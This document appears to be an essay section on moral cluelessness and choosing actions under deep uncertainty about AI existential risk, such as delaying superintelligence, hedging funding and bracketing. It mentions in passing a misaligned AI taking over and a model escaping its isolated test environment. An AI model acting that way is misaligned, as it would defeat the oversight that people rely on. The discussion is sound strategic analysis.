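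One reason for optimism about the future is that most people want good lives for themselves and often for others, while very few want suffering for its own sake. Much of today's suffering is a side effect that better technology could remove, for example by producing meat without animals. If humanity survives, people can also learn more about ethics and correct their mistakes. But that chance is worth little if a permanent dictatorship, or an AI with the wrong goals, makes all the important decisions.

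A commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* uses a similar worry to defend work on AI that is good at philosophy. The commenter argues that if there are moral truths and people align a superintelligence with mistaken moral views, the result could be worse than extinction. Better reasoning about ethics would then be part of making AI safe.

Whether preventing extinction is good or bad may depend on small probabilities. MacAskill's estimates in the previous section imply only a 4 to 7 percent chance that a future without AI takeover goes really well. If most other futures were worth little either way, a 1 percent chance of a future five times as bad as the best is good would cancel out a 5 percent chance of the best one. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate either probability, so people can reasonably disagree about the sign of extinction prevention when they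 consider only the distant future.

Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to go on living, and, as with a nuclear war, a speculative long-term benefit would not justify letting it happen. Doubt about whether the future will be good matters more for choosing how to protect humanity than for deciding whether to. The value of a project that only prevents extinction depends heavily on the future being good, whereas preventing a permanent dictatorship, or keeping a cruel government from controlling superintelligence, also makes that future better.

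## What should one do when the sign of an action is unknown?

People who agree that humanity should survive still have to work out which actions would help. Philosophers call people clueless when they have no adequate basis for judging whether an action would have better or worse consequences overall than the alternatives. If people were clueless about every choice, a funder could not work out what to do from estimates of launch risk and background hazard.

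### Lenman's argument

James Lenman presented the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong only because of its consequences. An action's consequences continue for as long as history does, but people can foresee only the first few. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates this with the story of Johann Kühberger, who rescued another boy from drowning in the Danube and later said that the boy was Adolf Hitler.

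Trivial actions have lasting effects too. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive. Everything those children do is then a consequence of stopping. Lenman concluded that people are almost entirely clueless about the actual consequences of their actions.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains why an action's unforeseen good and bad effects usually don't cancel out. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n, from about 8 units for 100 effects to about 80 for 10,000. With 10,000 such effects, a foreseen benefit of one unit raises the chance that the action turns out well from 50 percent to only about 50.4 percent.

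Greaves therefore agrees with Lenman about actual consequences, but not about expected ones. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. The two possibilities cancel exactly in expectation, so only the foreseen benefit remains. She calls these cases simple and considers them harmless.

Greaves's reply relies on a principle of indifference, which gives two possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours either. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can give contradictory answers. If we know only that a book's cover has one colour, the principle makes red 50 percent likely when we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 10 percent likely when we divide them into ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in general but thinks it works in clear cases, and points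 out that people use similar reasoning to interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

In Greaves's complex cases, we have some reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one action, different reasons to expect them to favour the other, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, which could be good or bad, and foreign funding might make governments less likely to provide health care themselves. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Delaying superintelligence is a similar case. We have reason to expect delay to help,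 because it gives alignment research more time, and reason to expect it to harm, because it could create a hardware overhang.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Greaves and Mogensen suggest that when the evidence is this unclear, a reasonable person might have a range of credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) instead of a single one. Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, under which an action is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value under *every* probability in the range.

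In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) describe a donor who can either fund malaria nets, worth 10 units to a child, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1 unit. Future people lose 100 units if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30 percent if the donor grants the wish, and anywhere from 30 to 80 percent if the donor buys nets. The expected value of the wish is then 6, and that of the nets is between −60 and +15. Since neither option is better throughout the range, the maximality rule permits both.

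A range of credences doesn't always prevent a decision. Suppose that a year's delay cuts the launch risk by 2 percent of its value, and that the background hazard could be anywhere between Ord's 0.036 percent and the 0.17 percent that would follow from a fivefold rise in pandemic risk. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, the delay raises the chance of survival by between 0.26 and 0.37 percentage points, so delaying is better on every estimate. If the launch risk starts at 5 percent, the effect is between −0.06 and +0.07 points, and the maximality rule permits either delaying or launching immediately.

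### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the ranges should be so wide that they never settle the matter. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025), part of a series of posts, he argues that people are unaware of many outcomes and picture others too vaguely to evaluate them. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers a huge variety of futures. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument with three premises:

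- to prefer an action on impartial grounds, people need a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner with their evidence would give it the higher expected value
- if they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason in either direction
- they understand the total consequences of every pair of actions that coarsely

If these premises are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action over another. People could still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

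The most common reply is that unknown effects cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing their direction is different from having evidence that they balance. In the previous section's example, an action had known effects of +1 and unknown effects that averaged zero. If that average could instead be anything from −5 to +5, the action's expected value could be anywhere from −4 to +6, so the known benefit would not determine its sign.

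Critics also object that the argument would make everyday decisions impossible, since eating a sandwich could have dangers nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni replies that people understand how sandwiches affect the body and have eaten many safely, but have neither kind of knowledge about civilisation after superintelligence. This seems right, but many questions about existential risk lie between these extremes. People have plenty of experience judging whether a vaccine works or an inspector can find a data centre, and much less judging whether a billion-year future will be good. The argument is therefore more convincing about the total value of an action than about its effect on survival over the next decade.

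### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues propose setting aside, or bracketing, the effects that people are clueless about. In their example, the donor can't tell which option is better for future people, so he or she ignores the effects on them and buys the nets, which are worth 10 units to the children, while the other option is worth 1. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each person separately and leaves out anyone for whom the better option is unclear. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups for whom one option is clearly better overall.

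Both top-down and bottom-up bracketing can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Bottom-up bracketing can also favour an option that has worse total consequences however the world turns out, so Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* suggests that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work for the distant future. In the forum discussion of the paper, however, a commenter objected that many people expect AI to endanger those alive today, including the people who receive malaria nets. Bracketing might therefore still favour AI safety work, but it could greatly change the best launch date for AI. Bostrom's model for people alive today gives a best delay of about 8 months when the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Someone who brackets out later generations would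 choose a similar delay, while someone who includes them might wait for decades.

### Using a best estimate anyway

Others accept that their estimates are unreliable but would still use them. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile credences, which are probabilities that further evidence could easily change. He argues that people make better decisions by settling on precise estimates and maximising expected value than by using ranges. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so he expects similar thinking to be at least somewhat useful for comparing actions.

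DiGiovanni replies that Lewis has no direct evidence that such intuitions track an action's total consequences. Past AI forecasts give some support to both sides. Experts predicted recent progress more accurately than the public did, so their judgement had some value. But nearly everyone erred in the same direction, and a shared bias can eliminate a small advantage over chance.

DiGiovanni's critics also argue that people who refuse to rank options can end up worse off through their own trades. They might exchange a slightly improved A for B, and then B for the original A. He answers that the objection holds only if people should ignore their earlier choices when making each new one, which he finds less plausible than his own premises. Someone who remembered giving up the improved A could refuse the second exchange.

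The debate remains unsettled. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays, and that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. One prizewinner, Magnus Vinding, proposed replacing the all-or-nothing maximality rule with degrees of preference. His formula calculates a score by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the example of a one-year delay, the score in favour of delay is nearly 6 if the launch risk is 20 percent, but only about 0.03 if it is 5 percent.

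This captures an important difference between the two cases, but the smaller score depends on where the range ends. If the highest plausible hazard were 0.2 percent instead of 0.17 percent, the score would be negative. One of the judges was also concerned that the edges of such ranges are too vague.

### Bostrom's practical advice

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom tentatively suggested that people who suspect they have missed a crucial consideration should avoid hasty action, especially if it is irreversible. Nobody can undo the failed launch of a superintelligence or the publication of a method for making viruses, whereas a company can resume training after a two-week pause. Waiting can also be irreversible, though, if a less careful rival launches first.

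Another suggestion is to invest in more analysis. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 6 units or lose 4, so its average value is 1. A perfectly reliable study would let a funder proceed only if the project was good, which would raise the average to 3. A study that was right 80 percent of the time would raise it to 2. One that was right 60 percent of the time would add nothing, because even after a bad result the project's average value would be zero, so the funder would have no reason to cancel it.

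Short timelines make research less valuable. If there were an even chance that superintelligence would arrive before the 80 percent study finished and make the project useless, waiting for the study would be worth 1 unit on average, the same as starting immediately. If the project is reversible, it would usually be better to start now and stop after a bad result. DiGiovanni suggests more general research that tests forecasting methods in fields where people have often discovered considerations that change an action's sign, to see which methods remain reliable.

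Bostrom also recommends changing one's estimates less than a new argument seems to require. Suppose an action looked worth +4 and a new argument implies it is worth −4. If similar arguments have failed about 30 percent of the time, the new estimate should be 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 4, or −1.6. The conclusion still reverses, but with less confidence. Discounting in this way is sensible for a speculative argument but would be dangerous when the evidence is a direct observation, such as a model escaping its isolated test environment.

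For uncertainty about ethics, Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates who counted only living people would disagree with delegates who cared most about humanity's survival about a pause of several decades. But with a 20 percent launch risk and Bostrom's later assumptions about safety progress, both groups would vote for a pause of about a year after the system exists, so people can agree on this first step without settling the larger moral question.

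Bostrom suggests that someone whose plans for the distant future keep reversing should give more weight to nearer goals until those plans become stable. He also recommends building civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with less emphasis on gaining new powers and more on using them well. Building this capacity could do harm by starting a commitment race, in which rivals who understand bargaining better hurry to make binding threats first. A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary doubted that such risks could outweigh the apparent benefits of wisdom and cooperation. The risks probably don't outweigh the benefits for institutions that help rivals check each other's promises, but better strategic advice for only one side could be harmful.

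### Signposts

A chess player can't calculate every game, so they look a few moves ahead and judge the position by simple features, such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. Bostrom wanted similar signposts for existential risk. A good signpost has a fairly clear sign, and people can tell whether a particular action moves the world towards it. The table lists some of his signposts with the tentative signs he gave them in 2014, and a rough judgement of how easily people could measure each signpost.

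| Signpost | Bostrom's view | How easily could people measure it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer hardware | Slower | Easily, from chip production and prices |
| Methods for controlling AI | Faster | With difficulty, because researchers disagree about progress |
| Lead of the first successful AI project | Longer, ideally many years | With difficulty, because companies keep secrets |
| Peace and cooperation | More | Fairly easily, from wars and treaties |
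| Synthetic biology | Slower | Fairly easily, but the same tools help make vaccines |
| Economic growth | Unclear | Easily, from national statistics |

Expected value would have a perfectly clear sign, but nobody could observe it. Economic growth can be observed, but its sign is unclear. Peace does reasonably well on both clarity of sign and observability. So does slower hardware progress, unless the background hazard is very high, in which case Bostrom thought people might want AI sooner.

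### Are McAleese's actions robustly positive?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese recommends robustly positive actions, which are very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios. He excludes speeding up AI so that it arrives before other technologies, and notes that slowing it down could also do net harm. He lists five kinds of action but raises almost no objections to them.

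He argues that AI safety research is unlikely to increase existential risk. The most serious objection is risk compensation. This is less likely with research that reveals dangers or keeps models secure than with techniques that make a risky system seem ready. Safety research as a whole still looks beneficial, but calling a project safety research doesn't guarantee that it is.

Research on existential risk and AI strategy could help the wrong people. A detailed study of how a pandemic might start could be useful to an attacker, and a convincing argument that the first superintelligence would give its owner decisive power could start a race to build it. Researchers can keep dangerous details private, though this prevents outsiders from finding their mistakes. With that precaution, strategy research is one of the safer items on the list, if it finishes in time to affect a decision.

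McAleese's third recommendation is research on other existential risks. Some defensive research creates the danger it is supposed to prevent, as when biologists make a virus more transmissible to study it. Monitoring sewage for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment carry much less of this risk. The recommendation is therefore robust for many defences, but not for everything researchers might call defensive.

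He also recommends creating a favourable global environment, including maintaining peace and avoiding climate change. One objection is that peaceful trade could bring superintelligence sooner. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year. Launching a year earlier would raise the risk by about 1.05 points. If a major war had a 1 percent chance of starting each year and would raise AI risk by 5 points, ten years of peace would prevent only about 0.5 points. Peace would make up the difference if it also made the world about 7 percentage points more likely to agree to delay superintelligence for ten years, which would cut the launch risk to about 12 percent. Even if it didn't, peace would prevent a great deal of death and suffering, so the objection is not a reason to oppose peace.

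Raising awareness of existential risk is probably the weakest item. McAleese particularly wants to inform key decision-makers, but leaders who believe that superintelligence is close and extremely powerful might try to build it first, or attack a rival before the rival builds it. The effect depends on what people learn. Governments have a reason to cooperate if they understand how launching a superintelligence could kill everyone, including the winner's own citizens, but emphasising the winner's military advantage encourages them to race.

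DiGiovanni would not accept any of these actions as robust. He models an AI safety project and finds it beneficial on some reasonable estimates and harmful on others. His objection shows that "robust" can only mean robust across the scenarios someone has considered. That kind of robustness still helps in choosing between actions, because an action that fails in a known scenario has one more problem than an action that doesn't.

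### When is hedging worthwhile?

If no single action is robust, a funder can combine actions that fail in different scenarios. Suppose action A is worth +4 if AI comes soon and −3 if it comes late, while action B is worth −1 and +3 in those cases. The table shows the results of dividing money between them.

| Share of money for A | AI soon | AI late | Average at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
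| 0% (only B) | −1 | +3 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | +1.8 | 0.9 |
| 36% | +0.82 | +0.82 | 0.82 |
| 50% | +1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 100% (only A) | +4 | −3 | 0.5 |

An equal mix of A and B is never negative, unlike either one alone, but it gives up 0.25 of B's average value. That is more than necessary, because any mix with 20 to 50 percent in A avoids a loss, and the mix with 20 percent gives up only 0.1.

If the units are percentage points of humanity's chance of survival, avoiding a loss is not in itself a good reason to hedge. Someone who is confident in the even odds and cares only about survival should choose B, which is equally likely to add 3 points or subtract 1, and so raises the overall chance of survival by 1 point. The equal mix raises it by only 0.75 points.

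Giving up the 0.25 makes sense if a loss does more damage than its size suggests, for instance because a funder that visibly caused harm would lose influence. In this example, the equal mix is better than B if a unit of loss counts more than 1.5 times as much as a unit of gain. It is also better if half the money achieves more than two-thirds of each action's effect, which might happen if the best projects are funded first.

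A hedge can also preserve a choice. Suppose a funder learns halfway through a programme whether AI is coming soon, but can expand A only if it has already hired people to work on A. If the funder begins with B alone and stops after learning that AI is near, its average result is 1.25. If it begins with an equal mix and then moves all its money to the better action, its average result is 2.125. The mix gives up some value in the first half, but much less than the funder gains from being able to switch.

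Uncertainty about the odds is another reason to mix A and B. B is better than A when the probability of early AI is below about 55 percent, but has a negative expected value when it is above 75 percent. Someone whose range for that probability runs from 20 to 90 percent can't rank A and B under the maximality rule. The equal mix has a positive expected value throughout that range, and the 36 percent mix has an expected value of 0.82 whatever the probability.

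Mixes can help clueless people reject some actions. Suppose action C is worth 0.5 whether AI comes soon or late. Neither A nor B is better than C at every probability in the range, but the 36 percent mix is, so there is no reason to choose C. Thornley (2026) won the competition with an argument of this kind in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He recommends excluding actions that are not best at any probability in the range and choosing one that is uniquely best at one or more of those probabilities.

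A judge replied that being best on one probability estimate is weak support for an action, since continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company could be best on one estimate and terrible on another. Thornley also accepted in the discussion that one of his practical tests for excluding actions doesn't work. His argument still shows that cluelessness about A and B doesn't have to make every other choice equally reasonable.

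### How to record an intervention

A written record makes it easier to see which assumption determines the sign. It should list the channels through which an intervention affects survival, the expected arrival date of superintelligence, and the value at which each assumption would change the sign of the total effect. The table does this for a law that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2031, assuming a 20 percent launch risk without the law and a rival whose launch would be one and a half times as risky.

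| Channel | Assumption | Effect on survival, in points | The law becomes harmful if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | Cuts launch risk by 3% of its value | +0.60 | the cut is below 1.9% |
| Background hazard | 0.1% a year | −0.08 | the hazard is above 0.38% |
| Hardware overhang | Raises launch risk by 1% of its value | −0.19 | the increase is above 2.2% |
| Rival launches first | 1% chance | −0.10 | the chance is above 3.1% |
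| Total | | +0.22 | |

The law is beneficial on these assumptions, and its sign depends much more on the pace of alignment research than on the background hazard. A funder who can afford one more study should therefore investigate alignment progress or the overhang before refining its estimate of nuclear risk. An omitted harm would have to be more than 0.22 points to make the law harmful overall.

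Each value in the last column comes from changing one assumption at a time. If the overhang raised the launch risk by 1.7 percent and the chance of a rival launching first were 2 percent, neither figure would pass its own limit, but together they would make the law slightly harmful. The record should therefore include a few plausible combinations, such as a large overhang and more rivals.

The result also depends on the assumed timeline. If superintelligence were instead due in 2045 and people had reduced the launch risk to 5 percent by then, a one-year delay would lower the chance of survival by about 0.02 points, with the other assumptions unchanged. The sign changes at a launch risk of about 6.2 percent. The funder should record this threshold and a date for checking it before new evidence arrives, so that it can't later move the threshold to protect a project it already supports.
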